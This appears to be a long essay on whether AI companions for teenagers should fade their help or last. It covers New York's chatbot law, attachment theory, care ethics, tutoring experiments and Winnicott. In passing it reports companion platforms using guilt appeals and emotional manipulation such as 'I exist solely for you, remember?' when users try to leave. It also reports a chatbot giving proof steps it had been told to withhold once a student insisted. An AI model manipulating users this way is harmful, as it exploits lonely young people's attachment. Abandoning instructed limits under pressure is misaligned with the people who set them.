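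A chatbot could still praise progress in plainer terms. The law doesn't define flattery, but a reply pointing out that her draft now names what she did wrong is feedback on the work. "You're amazing at this" is much riskier. An earlier version of the bill barred chatbots only from *prioritising* flattery over the user's safety, according to a letter opposing it from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group (CCIA (2026)). The final text has no such comparison, so it covers harmless flattery too. The chatbot is also barred from telling her that today's draft is clearer than the one from September if the September draft concerned her private life, though it may tell her that today's draft is clear.

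These rules would allow a chatbot to fade within a single conversation, starting with an example, moving on to hints, and then letting her write the last message alone. But they would make it very difficult to build a companion that fades over a school year. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, says in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) that it is unclear where "ordinary conversational responsiveness" ends and barred behaviour begins. A cautious company would probably leave out any feature that might be barred.

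### Whether young users would go elsewhere

CCIA warned in its letter that the bill could push minors towards foreign companions outside American jurisdiction, or towards an underground market. The attorney general can act against operators outside New York, but would struggle to collect a fine from an anonymous developer abroad. Young people who go to the trouble of finding such an app are also likely to be those who most want a companion. If many of them are lonely, the policy would fail some of the children it most needs to protect and leave them with products with no limits.

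Supporters of prevention can answer that most young users never look for a companion. Most use general assistants, and rules for mainstream products would cover a child who starts with homework questions and gradually begins confiding in the assistant. Such rules could prevent many attachments even if some determined teenagers got round them. The objection that teenagers will switch products also applies to fading, because a boy whose companion starts to step back can install another that won't. If the risk of switching is decisive, it favours companions that don't step back at all.

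Young people might also make a friend of whatever chatbot they are allowed to use, which would badly undermine a law that covered only products sold as companions. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have been trying to get some of their key products exempted from state rules, and an exemption for general assistants would leave a large gap. New York's broad definition avoids this gap, but the Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version also covered homework tools, language-learning apps and accessibility software. Legislators later renamed the covered systems from "advanced chatbots" to "covered AI companions" but kept almost the same definition.

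CCIA claimed that the bill would effectively eliminate tutoring that adapts to the pupil. That seems exaggerated for the final text, because a tutor can still adjust during a lesson, and a pupil's trouble with fractions may not count as a "personal matter". But the law is unclear on this, and tutoring isn't among the named exemptions.

Weaker cues may lead to fewer and weaker attachments, but even a chatbot that follows all these rules will not prevent every one. Neugnot-Cerioli expects adolescents to relate to these systems socially whether developers intend it or not, and the children in Kim and colleagues' experiment felt some closeness even to the plainer chatbot. Many young people will turn to it when they are upset. Yanes cites a survey by the research organisation Rand in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed.

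If a girl becomes attached anyway, New York's rule on memory would prevent the chatbot from using what she had confided in earlier sessions to judge whether she was coping better or to help her rely on it less. The company could still count her visits and limit her time.

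## The case for companions that may last

Supporters of fading and of prevention both treat years of reliance on a companion as something to avoid, but others doubt that it is a problem. Adults keep relying on sisters, doctors and old friends without being expected to outgrow them, so perhaps companions don't need to be designed to become less needed either. This argument draws on writing about human attachment and care, and parts of it don't apply to chatbots.

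### The secure base

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby, who founded attachment theory, thought that children become independent by having someone to depend on. Bowlby (1956) attacked the popular belief that too much attention spoils children and keeps them from learning to manage without it. The "spoilt" children he saw in child guidance clinics had often lived through rejection, harsh discipline or separation. He wrote that toddlers who can count on their mothers begin to grow away from them in their fourth and fifth years with little encouragement, and that mothers who try to force independence "usually delay its growth". He thought the need for attachment weakens with age but probably never disappears. Adults show it openly when ill or in danger.

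Three decades later, Bowlby's *The Role of Attachment in Personality Development and Psychopathology* described the attachment figure as a secure base. Someone who knows that a parent will respond when called feels safe enough to explore, and returns when frightened, tired or unwell. A child of two and a half may manage half a day away. By adolescence the excursions last weeks or months, yet Bowlby considered a secure home base "indispensable" even then. The psychologist Mary Ainsworth's *Attachments Beyond Infancy* (1989) adds that adolescents start looking for a partner of their own age, and that most adults stay attached to their parents, though their parents are involved in less of their lives. On this account, people depend on others throughout life, although whom they depend on and how often change as they grow up.

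The theory challenges the method of fading as well as its goal. If reliable support makes people independent, a companion that plans to step back could leave its user more anxious and less adventurous than one that stays. *The dependency paradox in close relationships* (2007) tested the link between support and independence in two studies of couples, using the partners' own reports, laboratory observation, an experiment that varied how much a partner helped during a task, and six months of follow-up. People whose partners accepted their dependence when they needed support tended to be more self-sufficient. But the partners were human and were responding to a need, so the finding doesn't support a companion that keeps helping a girl with apologies she can already write.

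In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a Harvard Business School working paper, Julian De Freitas (2026) applies attachment theory to companions. He looks for four signs of attachment: users stay close to the companion, feel distress at losing it, turn to it for comfort (a safe haven), and draw on it for the confidence to do other things (a secure base). He finds some evidence of all four, though it is most tentative for the secure base. De Freitas doesn't want society to prevent attachment to companions, since it can be beneficial. He would keep their steady availability and empathic replies, but remove abrupt updates, unreliable responses to crises, and the distress companions display when a user leaves.

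The secure base matters most here because its purpose is to support exploration. Ainsworth counts both comfort and the ability to move off confidently as parts of a secure attachment. A boy who feels better after talking to his companion and then goes to football practice may be using it as a secure base. If he feels better but stays in his room every evening, the companion is only a safe haven, and Bowlby's theory gives no reason to consider that a good outcome.

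Some companions do the reverse of what a secure base should do. De Freitas cites an audit of five major companion platforms that found all five used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave, with lines such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), an interview study, describes a woman whose companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. Bowlby described a similar reversal in some mothers who, anxious since their own childhoods, turn to their child for security. The child, burdened with looking after her, has trouble building a social life outside the family.

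Something similar may happen to teenagers with chatbots. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. One poster felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though the poster knew the chatbot wasn't real. Bowlby's work would support a companion only if it made going out into the world easier.

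A lasting companion would also have to share the role of attachment figure with people. Bowlby thought the function of attachment was protection, provided by a familiar person ready to come and help in an emergency. If a girl is frightened at a party at three in the morning, an AI companion can talk to her, but she needs a person to pick her up.

### Whether independence is the right measure

Care ethics, a branch of moral philosophy that starts from relationships between people who need care and people who give it, offers a more radical objection. Kittay (2011), in *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability*, writes partly as the mother of Sesha, who was then 40, doesn't speak and needs help with everything she does. Teaching will never make Sesha self-supporting. If independence were the measure of a dignified life, hers would fall short however much she enjoyed music, food and company.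 Kittay argues that independence is a "mere fiction" for everyone, because all people move in and out of dependence through childhood, illness and old age. She cites the psychologist Carol Gilligan, who found that high-school girls sometimes described dependence as the opposite of independence and sometimes as the opposite of isolation.

A fifteen-year-old whose chronic illness keeps her in bed for half of most weeks may be too tired to keep up with her friends' group chat. On bad days she might talk to a companion instead, because her replies to it can wait an hour. The case for fading depends on her abilities growing, but her illness may not improve, and a company that judged its companion by whether she needed it less would have to count every relapse as a failure. Contingency would let the companion do more for her during a relapse, but no designer can promise that the total help it gives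 her will shrink. Knox and colleagues, who want companions to have endings, acknowledge that companions might particularly help people whose disabilities keep them out of ordinary social life.

Disability researchers have had this argument about other technologies. In *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026) analysed 90 papers on technology and disabled people's social lives, and found that they tended to equate autonomy with doing things alone. Yet a disabled person may prefer help, and someone left to struggle alone may not have chosen it. Jang and colleagues would replace the question "Can they do it?" with "Do they get to decide?" For the fifteen-year-old, that means asking her which kinds of help she wants to outgrow. She might want to learn to repair a quarrel as much as any healthy girl, and still want company on bad days for as long as she has them.

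Kittay's ethics gives much less support to the companion itself. She distinguishes the labour of care from the attitude, an investment in another person's well-being, and holds that labour without the attitude "will not be good care", because only an attentive carer can understand what the other person requires. Kittay (1995) wrote earlier that who does the caring often matters as much as the care. She also insists that trust is justified only by a trustworthy person. A chatbot can do some of the labour, such as keeping the girl company through a bad night. But it can't take responsibility for the care as a nurse or a father can, and the company that is legally responsible for it has never met her. Kittay's argument is therefore a stronger case for giving the girl more human care than for thinking a companion could supply it.

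The view that Kittay argues against suits a companion better. Many disability activists think of assistance as a kind of prosthesis. Judy Heumann, a founder of the Independent Living Movement, said that independence means "being able to make independent decisions", whoever or whatever does the physical work. A prosthesis needs no caring attitude, so on this view a companion could be a lasting aid, like a wheelchair. But unlike a wheelchair, a companion can try to persuade its user to keep using it. Jang and colleagues reserve the word "dependence" for help on terms someone else has imposed. By their standard, a girl whose companion can change character overnight because of a company's update is dependent on that company, even if she is happy with the arrangement.

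It is also risky to assume that every disabled teenager is better off with a companion that never withdraws. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of research on AI safety for young people, raises the concern that autistic adolescents could come to expect the same unlimited patience from people that they get from a companion. Still, Kittay and the activists agree that continuing to rely on help with a permanent need does not mean the help has failed, and any goal of fading has to respect this.

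### When the alternative is nobody

Some young people turn to a companion because they have no one else. *What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of forums for parents and teenagers, gives "I have no-one else to talk to" as an example of how posters explain what AI offers them. The posters Namvarpour and colleagues studied described unavailable parents, friends who didn't know how to respond, and professional help that required permission or an appointment. One had used an app to cope with mental-health problems and then lost access for being under age. Others accepted limits for younger users and a ban on sexual material but objected to losing comfort and creative play as well.

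Psychologists use the term "relatedness" for the need to feel connected, cared for and important to others. Removing a companion doesn't remove this need, and *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) argues that people turn to AI companions when their attachment needs go unmet. An isolated boy who loses his companion at sixteen is at least as isolated as before, and the loss itself may hurt him. *Systemization of Knowledge* therefore cautions against relying on restriction alone.

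However, companions don't meet the need equally well for everyone. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) describes experiences of relatedness with them as highly variable, depending on how a user interprets and structures the relationship. One of the Reddit posters said that the chatbot provided most of what they wanted, and that real people now found it harder to meet their expectations. If this is common, a companion could also help prolong the isolation that justifies its use. Studies of users' social lives can test this possibility.

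The argument is also a weaker defence of *lasting* companions than it first looks, because it applies only while the boy has nobody. If he joins a chess club in the spring and makes two friends there, his earlier isolation is no reason for the companion to remain as important to him as it was in the winter. Adults could also often do something about such isolation, but school staff who know he has a companion might feel less urgency about finding him a counsellor, and a stopgap would then become the only help he gets. His isolation does justify having adults help him find people before they expect him to manage with less of the companion.

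### The claim to choose

Teenagers reread the same novel, fill diaries and tell their troubles to the dog. Adults generally let them, without asking when they will stop, and some adults still keep a childhood toy. A sixteen-year-old could reasonably ask why her companion should be different, particularly since Jang and colleagues' question about who gets to decide also applies to people who aren't disabled.

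She could add that adolescents need practice at choosing. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) cites research suggesting that heavy outside control, such as monitoring or blocking content, limits teenagers' capacity to regulate themselves. Privacy matters too. In the later Reddit study, one poster had tried out different pronouns with a chatbot because it felt less awkward than trying them with a person. Another gained the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. Adolescents have long used diaries to work out such things, but with a chatbot they can also rehearse the conversation.

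But a diary also stays as its owner left it, and it never sends her a message asking where she has been. A dog is closer to a companion because it responds to her and makes demands on her, but those demands come from real needs, and no company adjusts them to keep her at home. Her claim to choose for herself is therefore a strong reply to someone who disapproves of a harmless comfort, but a weak defence of guilt appeals, which interfere with her choice to leave. The claim is also stronger for a seventeen-year-old than for a ten-year-old.

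Alex Ambrose (2026) brings a milder form of this view to the policy debate in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank. She agrees that suicides and other tragedies show a need for regulation, but opposes banning chatbots for all minors, checking every user's age and setting time limits by regulation. She also thinks legislators should stop blaming sycophancy and stop talking about "addiction". She favours measures that address documented harms without cutting children off from useful tools, including rules for conversations about suicide, more research, and controls that let parents set time limits themselves.

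ITIF's *Our Supporters* page lists Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, several of which sell chatbots that such laws would cover. ITIF describes itself as independent and nonpartisan. Its funding doesn't make Ambrose wrong, but it is a reason to check her claims against evidence from other sources.

Ambrose's proposals also give the choice mainly to parents. She wants Congress to require operating systems to offer a "child flag" that parents could switch on to tell apps the user is under age. A child whose parents never set the flag would get no protection from it, whereas New York treats users as minors until a company has checked their age. Parents who don't realise that their teenager uses chatbots are unlikely to set it. And a girl who confides in a companion because of trouble at home may not want her parents to decide whether she can keep it. Ambrose makes a reasonable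 case against blanket bans, but she doesn't argue that a companion should last.

### Available for life, or needed every day

Two seventeen-year-olds might still have the companions they started using at thirteen. One hasn't used hers since the summer, but writes to it for an hour on the night her grandfather dies. The other can't settle an ordinary disagreement at school until hers has told her what to think. Both cases would be failures under a rule that every companion must become redundant, and both would be acceptable under a rule that users may keep whatever they like.

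Attachment theory separates the two cases. Ainsworth, in *Object Relations, Attachment & Dependency*, distinguishes dependency, which varies with the situation's demands, from attachment, which lasts across distance and time. The first girl has something like an attachment, and she can go months without her companion. The second needs hers every day, though no illness or lasting impairment explains it. Supporters of fading could accept the first girl's companion without conceding much, because they mainly object to help that replaces an ability she could gain. Defenders of lasting companions who rely on Bowlby have reason to worry about the second girl, because she isn't exploring.

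How often a young person uses a companion is a poor measure of how much she needs it. A better test is whether she can get on with ordinary life between conversations, as far as her circumstances allow. A fifteen-year-old with a chronic illness, for example, may have good reason to need her companion on most days.

An attachment can last after the service ends. Ainsworth gives the example of a therapist. When therapy ends, patients usually stop seeing the therapist, but they may go on valuing the relationship and drawing on it. A companion could likewise still matter to a thirty-year-old who last used it at sixteen.

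A company can't guarantee that a companion will be available for life, because it may close, raise its prices or replace the model behind a familiar character. A secure base depends on the user's confidence that help will come, so a companion that tells a thirteen-year-old it will always be there invites her to rely on a promise its maker may be unable to keep. It would be more honest to tell her that she can come back for as long as the service runs, and to help her find people she can turn to if it ends.

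## Whether withdrawing help gradually makes people more independent

Gradually reducing a companion's help, known as fading, makes users more independent only if they manage better afterwards than they otherwise would. Researchers have tested this idea, or parts of it, with small children building a pyramid, medical students practising CPR, and adults solving fraction problems and writing programs. The evidence for fading is weaker than its popularity among teachers suggests, partly because the best-known experiment in its favour has failed to replicate.

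### The pyramid experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of Four Face-to-Face Teaching Strategies*, a 1978 paper by the psychologists David Wood, Heather Wood and David Middleton, tested how well young children could build a wooden pyramid alone after tutors had taught them. David Wood describes the toy in his 2002 talk *The Why?*. It has 21 blocks, which the child joins with pegs and holes to make levels of different sizes. The child then stacks the levels from largest to smallest.

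Wood lists five amounts of help that a tutor can give, starting with the least:

1. Encourage the child in general terms, for example by telling her to have a go.
2. Suggest something specific, such as looking for the next biggest blocks.
3. Make the suggestion and also point.
4. Set up the next step so that the child only has to choose between two options.
5. Demonstrate the step.

One group of children had a contingent tutor, who gave more help after a failure and less after a success. The other tutors only demonstrated, only gave spoken instructions, or switched between the two.

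The education writer Carl Hendrick points out in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding* that each group had just eight children. The children with contingent tutors outscored the other groups by 3.25 to 5.69 standard deviations, a difference almost never seen between teaching methods. If scores follow a bell curve, even the lower figure means that an average child in the contingent group would outscore more than 99.9% of the children in a comparison group.

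In *What it takes to tutor*, Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 285 three-year-olds. They published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance and randomly assigned the children to the same four kinds of teaching. This time, the children with contingent tutors did no better than the others when they worked alone. According to Hendrick, the groups were alike in how well, efficiently and independently they built, and the analysis gave strong evidence that contingent teaching had no effect.

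Worse tutoring doesn't explain the different result, since tutors in the replication followed their instructions 68.9% of the time, against 70% in 1978. The three comparison groups also performed much as they had in the original. Only the contingent groups differed, because the eight children in 1978 had attempted the task far more often than those in the replication. In a group that small, a few unusually keen children could have produced the whole effect.

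Nienke Smit, who led the replication, told Hendrick that attention may have affected the result. Many of the three-year-olds lost interest, and the older ones did much better than the younger ones, so contingent teaching might still work for children who can concentrate for longer. In Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research*, she also says that the result does not mean scaffolding never works. Wood said in 2002 that about twenty studies of scaffolding and contingent tutoring had supported the idea fairly well. But Hendrick reports that only two of the earlier studies had tried to test the 1978 result in a similar way, and both were small.

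The replication weakens the claim that adjusting help from moment to moment works better than simpler teaching. It provides less evidence about withdrawing help, since the tutors in all four groups stopped helping before the test.

Averages over many studies are more favorable to scaffolding, but they don't isolate the effect of fading either. Belland, Walker and Kim (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Meta-Analysis to Synthesize the Influence of Contexts of Scaffolding*, cite two earlier reviews in which students with scaffolding scored 0.53 and 0.46 standard deviations higher than students without it. A gain of 0.46 would take an average student to about the 68th percentile of the comparison group. Their own analysis covers 56 studies of software that helps students with open-ended problems in science and mathematics, and compares scores before and after its use. Their inclusion criteria didn't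 require the software to reduce its help over time, so the gains could have come from good hints that were never withdrawn. The gains were strong at most levels of education, but not in secondary education, which covers most teenagers.

### Gradual against sudden withdrawal

An experiment on CPR training comes closer to the question. In *From Scaffolding to Internalization*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught adults, mostly medical students, to do chest compressions on a manikin. Learners wore a headset that showed a coloured ring over the manikin's chest, indicating whether their compressions were deep and fast enough. Air pressure inside the chest also changed how hard it was to press, so that learners could feel the right depth.

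One group of 12 had all this help for three rounds. Another group of 12 had full help in the first round, weaker help in the second that mostly appeared when they made mistakes, and only brief warnings in the third. Everyone then performed CPR without help, first on the same day and again 30 days later.

| Accuracy without help | Constant help in training | Fading help in training |
|---|---|---|
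| Depth, same day | 81.8% | 78.5% |
| Rate, same day | 85.1% | 82.6% |
| Depth, after 30 days | 73.0% | 74.8% |
| Rate, after 30 days | 77.9% | 79.7% |

The people trained with constant help did better on the first day but forgot more over the month. Their accuracy on depth fell by 8.8 percentage points, compared with 3.7 points for the people whose help had faded. If Dong and colleagues had tested only on the first day, they would have concluded that fading did harm. Three-quarters of the fading group also said that they had come to rely more on what their own bodies felt.

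This experiment is evidence for gradual withdrawal because it compared help that faded with constant help that stopped suddenly. But the fading group led by less than two percentage points after a month. Although the researchers' statistical tests support fading, the experiment needs repeating because the difference was so small and each group had only 12 people. The schedule was fixed in advance, although the researchers use the word "adaptive". Help shrank after each round whether or not a learner had improved, so the experiment doesn't show that a trainer should wait for signs of progress.

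Dong and colleagues limit their advice to training. For a device that guides a rescuer during a real emergency, they think constant support is probably better, because the aim is to get the compressions right at that moment.

### What happens when AI help ends

There is little reason to withdraw help gradually unless constant help does harm. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, looked for such harm in three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. Some participants could ask OpenAI's GPT-5 for help in a sidebar while they worked through a set of problems. The chatbot already had the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for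 wrong answers, so Liu and colleagues treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: after AI help / never had AI | Skipped: after AI help / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first result probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people who were bad at fractions could reach three by using the chatbot's answers. The second experiment fixed this flaw by starting with a short test without AI. The gap in problems solved shrank to six points, and the gap in problems skipped became small enough to be due to chance.

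How people used the chatbot seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those with access said they had mainly asked for answers, and this group later solved 65% of the problems alone. People who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as those who never had AI. The groups had scored similarly beforehand, but participants chose how to use the chatbot, so those who wanted hints may have been more interested in learning.

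Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people give up sooner. Ordinary effort may feel slow to people used to getting answers within seconds, and people who never work alone don't find out what they can do. Both reasons could plausibly apply to a teenager whose companion calms her down quickly every time, though experiments with fraction problems can't confirm that. The AI sessions lasted only minutes and the tests followed immediately, so nobody knows whether the harm would last until the next day or grow over a year. The experiments support the premise that help can replace practice, but they don't show that fading is the remedy, because no group had its help withdrawn gradually.

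Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, followed 153 students for much longer, in a university course on mathematical proof. They randomly gave some students earlier access to two tools. One was a chatbot, and the other commented on a proof only after the student had submitted an attempt. While only the early group had the tools, its homework scores were 2.56 points higher than the later group's, after adjustment for earlier homework. On the next exam, which everyone took without AI, the early group averaged 69.95 and the later group 71.52. That difference could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign that better homework had led to better exam results.

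Once all the students had access to the chatbot, each additional 100 messages a student sent it was associated with a score 3.02 points lower on the following exam. Less confident students sent more messages. Chen and colleagues adjusted for confidence and earlier grades, but students who were starting to struggle may still have asked for more help, so this doesn't show that the messages lowered their scores. Using the feedback tool was not associated with lower scores. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and made a mathematical mistake in both conversations that the researchers discuss at length. A current model would probably explain proofs better, but it would also give students better answers to copy.

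For teenagers, the most relevant trial is by Bastani and colleagues (2025), who gave high-school students GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, these students later did worse without the AI, and a version built to tutor them instead of just giving answers only partly reduced the harm. So how a chatbot helps matters at school age too. But a tutor that holds back answers isn't necessarily fading its help, because it can give the same kind of hints for years.

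Hints alone may also teach less than people hope. Chen and colleagues describe a programming experiment by Bassner and colleagues (2026) in which some students had an AI tutor that gave hints, some had unrestricted ChatGPT and some had no AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise, but neither gained significantly more knowledge than the group without AI.

### Deciding when to help less

A tutor who plans to withdraw help has to judge when to do so. By 2002, Wood no longer thought this was straightforward, and admitted that he couldn't say in advance how long to let a particular learner struggle. Older tutoring software could reduce its help after a correct move, but a chatbot often has only a message to judge from.

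Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, tried to solve this problem with CoMeT, a programming environment with an AI tutor. Each task depends on a few decisions, such as whether a discount on a bus fare applies before or after a surcharge. The tutor has three levels of help for each decision. At level 1, it names the decision and points to where the answer can be found. At level 2, it asks again with a specific hint. At level 3, it works through a similar problem and asks the learner to apply the same reasoning. If all three fail, the tutor makes that decision itself, explains why, and continues.

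The rule can be written as a formula. Let $r_t$ be the level of help at turn $t$, and let $\tau_t$ be 1 if the learner made use of the help and 0 if not. Then the next level is

$$r_{t+1} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \tau_t = 1 \\ r_t + 1 & \text{if the tutor gave help and } \tau_t = 0 \\ r_t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The last line covers turns such as a simple factual question, which the tutor just answers. Here is an invented example of the rule over four turns:

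| Turn | Level | The tutor's help | The learner's response | $\tau_t$ | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Asks whether the discount or the surcharge comes first, and points to her plan | Asks the tutor to write the program | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | Asks again, and hints that the order changes the total | Replies that she has no idea | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | Works through a restaurant bill with a voucher and a service charge | Changes her plan to subtract the discount first | 1 | 1 |
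| 4 | 1 | Asks whether nine o'clock exactly counts as peak time | Decides that it does | 1 | 1 |

If she had ignored the restaurant bill, the level would have risen to 4, and the tutor would have chosen the order for her.

After a success, the help drops straight to the lowest level instead of declining step by step. The formula adjusts help to the learner's performance within a single task, but it doesn't reduce the total amount of help over weeks, so a learner could move up and down the same three levels for a year.

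Hou and colleagues had 131 adults complete three tasks, each with a different tutor. One tutor was CoMeT's, one answered questions and wrote code on request, and one only asked questions unless a learner gave up or had been stuck for a long time. On a five-point scale, frustration averaged 2.44 with CoMeT's tutor, 2.02 with the on-request tutor and 2.73 with the question-only tutor. CoMeT's tutor gave the full answer in 6% of sessions, compared with 16% for the question-only tutor and 60% for the on-request tutor. But it wrote more code per session than the on-request tutor, about 25 lines compared with 15. People stayed with it for longer and received help one decision at a time. A contingent helper may therefore give more help in total than an ordinary chatbot.

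The researchers also looked at 515 occasions on which CoMeT's tutor had reduced its help. They counted a reduction as failed on a decision if the tutor later had to settle that decision itself. Learners who had explained themselves fully did no better than those who had said little. The tutor later had to settle 30.3% of the open decisions after a full explanation, and 20.4% when the learner had only said that all was well. It had to settle 65% when the learner had written about a different decision.

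The important factor was whether the reply concerned the decision the tutor had asked about. Hou and colleagues think that even a short reply on the right subject shows that the person took in the question. However, the 65% figure is based on only 20 decisions. The gap was smaller when the researchers compared all the replies that addressed the point (28.8%) with all those that didn't (40.3%).

These results all came while the tutor was still available, and nobody tested the learners without it afterwards. The experiment therefore shows when a tutor can safely step back during a task, but not whether stepping back taught anyone to program. In CoMeT, it is also easier to believe a learner who says she is fine, because her program still has to pass its tests.

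### When holding back fails

Withholding help works only if the learner stays and keeps trying. Hou and colleagues cite a study in which 885 students could switch off the restrictions on an AI tutor, and half of them did. In another, pupils whose AI only asked questions did the minimum at first and eventually refused to work with it. One learner who had wanted a straight answer said "my brain couldn't get the grasp of it". According to the research that Hou and colleagues draw on, struggling with a problem can help people learn, but only if someone later helps them make sense of their attempts.

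Learners can also get past a chatbot's restrictions by pressing it for answers. Chen and colleagues instructed their chatbot not to give final answers or complete steps of a proof. When one student told it "I don't know, tell me," it gave a step, and when the student then demanded the answer outright, it gave another. If a chatbot treats every complaint as a sign that the student needs help, it will reward complaining.

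Experiments can understate how often people quit. Of the 162 people who started Hou and colleagues' study, 21 finished no task, and the analysis includes only people who finished all three. A teenager at home can quit even more easily, by switching to another chatbot.

Hou and colleagues mention a study of more patient help, in which step-by-step support from a language model raised accuracy during lessons but made weaker learners dependent on it. Wood writes that children who struggle are less likely than others to ask for help when they need it, and less able to use it when they get it. A companion that waits for these children to ask may therefore leave them stuck, but if it steps in whenever they struggle, it may never withdraw its help.

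The frequency of help also matters. In a Dutch classroom experiment that Hou and colleagues also cite, pupils aged 12 to 15 worked in small groups. Help that closely matched what the pupils understood improved their achievement only when teachers gave it infrequently. When teachers helped often, less closely matched help worked better. A companion on a teenager's phone is available all day, so judging each reply well may not be enough if it helps too often.

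### From solving problems to being comforted

Most of these tasks have a right answer or a clear standard. A chest compression should be five to six centimetres deep, and a program either passes its tests or doesn't. Some of what a companion helps with is fairly similar. A girl can learn a breathing exercise and do it a month later without prompts, much as the medical students did with CPR. She can also check whether her draft of an apology mentions what she did wrong, although only her friend can decide whether it is good enough. For techniques like these, the CPR result gives a modest reason to expect that gradually reducing prompts would help, and a good reason not to judge the outcome on the same day.

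Comfort is different because being comforted isn't a task someone can fail. A boy who still cries after an hour of talking about his grandfather's death has done nothing wrong, and if he cheers up, that doesn't show that he could have calmed himself. CoMeT's rule requires a value for $\tau_t$ at every turn, and there is no sensible way to assign one here. A companion that counted tears as failure would give him more attention while he cried and less once he felt better, so he might learn that he loses company by recovering. If he said "I'm fine", that would be weak evidence that he was, since people often say so when they aren't.

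The participants also differ from the young people who use companions. The experiments on CPR, CoMeT, fractions and proofs involved adults, and the pyramid experiments involved small children. Most of the evidence here on teenagers comes from the mathematics trial and the Dutch classrooms, which both concerned schoolwork.

The medical students also had no relationship with the manikin, so when its air pressure stopped guiding them, they lost some useful information but had no reason to feel rejected. A teenager might well feel rejected when a companion that used to soothe her begins to hold back. Bowlby's theory suggests that she would become less independent, while supporters of fading expect her to learn to soothe herself. These experiments can't show which is right, because nobody in them had turned to the tutor for comfort.

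## Whether young people outgrow comfort objects, and whether a companion resembles one

We can learn little about comfort from teaching experiments, but childhood comfort objects are another precedent. Many small children can't sleep without a particular blanket or soft toy, and some years later they can, although nobody trained them to. If an AI companion resembles a blanket, teenagers might outgrow it in the same way, and designers wouldn't have to plan its withdrawal. This depends on whether children really outgrow these objects, and on how much a chatbot has in common with one.

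### Winnicott's account

In *Transitional Objects and Transitional Phenomena*, Winnicott (1958), a paediatrician and psychoanalyst, describes how babies come to treasure a corner of a blanket, a bundle of wool or even a tune, usually starting between four and twelve months. He thought the object helped with the lifelong strain everyone feels in keeping their inner world of feelings and fantasies separate from, but connected to, the outer world they share with others. He placed an intermediate area between the two worlds, to which both contribute. A blanket, for example, is a real piece of cloth, but much of its comfort comes from the baby.

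Adults don't ask the baby whether she invented the blanket's powers or found them there, and because nobody challenges her, she can rest. Winnicott thought adults find the same kind of rest in art and religion.

He listed seven qualities of the baby's relation to the object. The baby assumes rights over it. She cuddles it and sometimes mauls it, and it has to survive both. It must never change unless she changes it, so a mother may let it get dirty and smelly, knowing that washing it could destroy its meaning. It must also seem to have some warmth or life of its own. Adults can see that it comes from outside the baby, but for her it comes neither from outside nor from inside.

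The last quality Winnicott describes is that a healthy child gradually becomes less attached to the object over several years. "It is not forgotten and it is not mourned", he wrote. It loses its meaning because the child comes to find in play, and later in the whole of cultural life, what they once found only in the blanket.

Eleven-year-old Angus told Winnicott rather shyly about a purple rabbit with red eyes. He said he used to throw it around and had given it to Jeremy because it was naughty. "It still visits me," he said, adding that he liked it to. His mother was surprised that he remembered the rabbit.

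Winnicott thought that some children continue to need the object past the usual age, at bedtime or when they are lonely, and that a child who has given it up may need it again when threatened with deprivation.

### The mother steps back, but the blanket stays

The same paper describes a mother who gradually does less for her baby. People who compare companions to teddy bears can easily confuse this with what happens to the bear. The mother meets her baby's needs almost perfectly at first, then less and less, at the pace the baby becomes able to cope with her lapses. The baby learns that frustration ends, and begins to remember and imagine things while waiting. Winnicott thought that if the mother kept meeting every need exactly, the baby would have trouble experiencing her as real, because an object that behaves perfectly is "no better than an hallucination".

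This is very close to what supporters of fading want, including the idea that the learner's progress should set the pace. It also gives them an argument against companions that always agree and always answer.

Parents don't try to make a child need her comfort blanket less. They take it on holiday and turn the car round if they have left it behind, and it is as soft when she is five as when she was one. The blanket comes to matter less to her because her interests widen.

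A companion could work like either the mother or the blanket. Suppose a fourteen-year-old talks to one every Friday evening because she is lonely. If it worked like the mother, it would become a little slower to soothe her as she learned to soothe herself, and she would use it less because it had changed. If it worked like the blanket, it would stay just as comforting, but she might use it less because she now had choir on Fridays.

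Winnicott gives some reasons for caution about putting a product in the mother's role. He thought her gradual adjustment depends on devotion to one particular infant, "not on cleverness or intellectual enlightenment". He based his account on clinical work and wrote it about babies, so designers can't use it to work out how quickly a companion should step back from a teenager.

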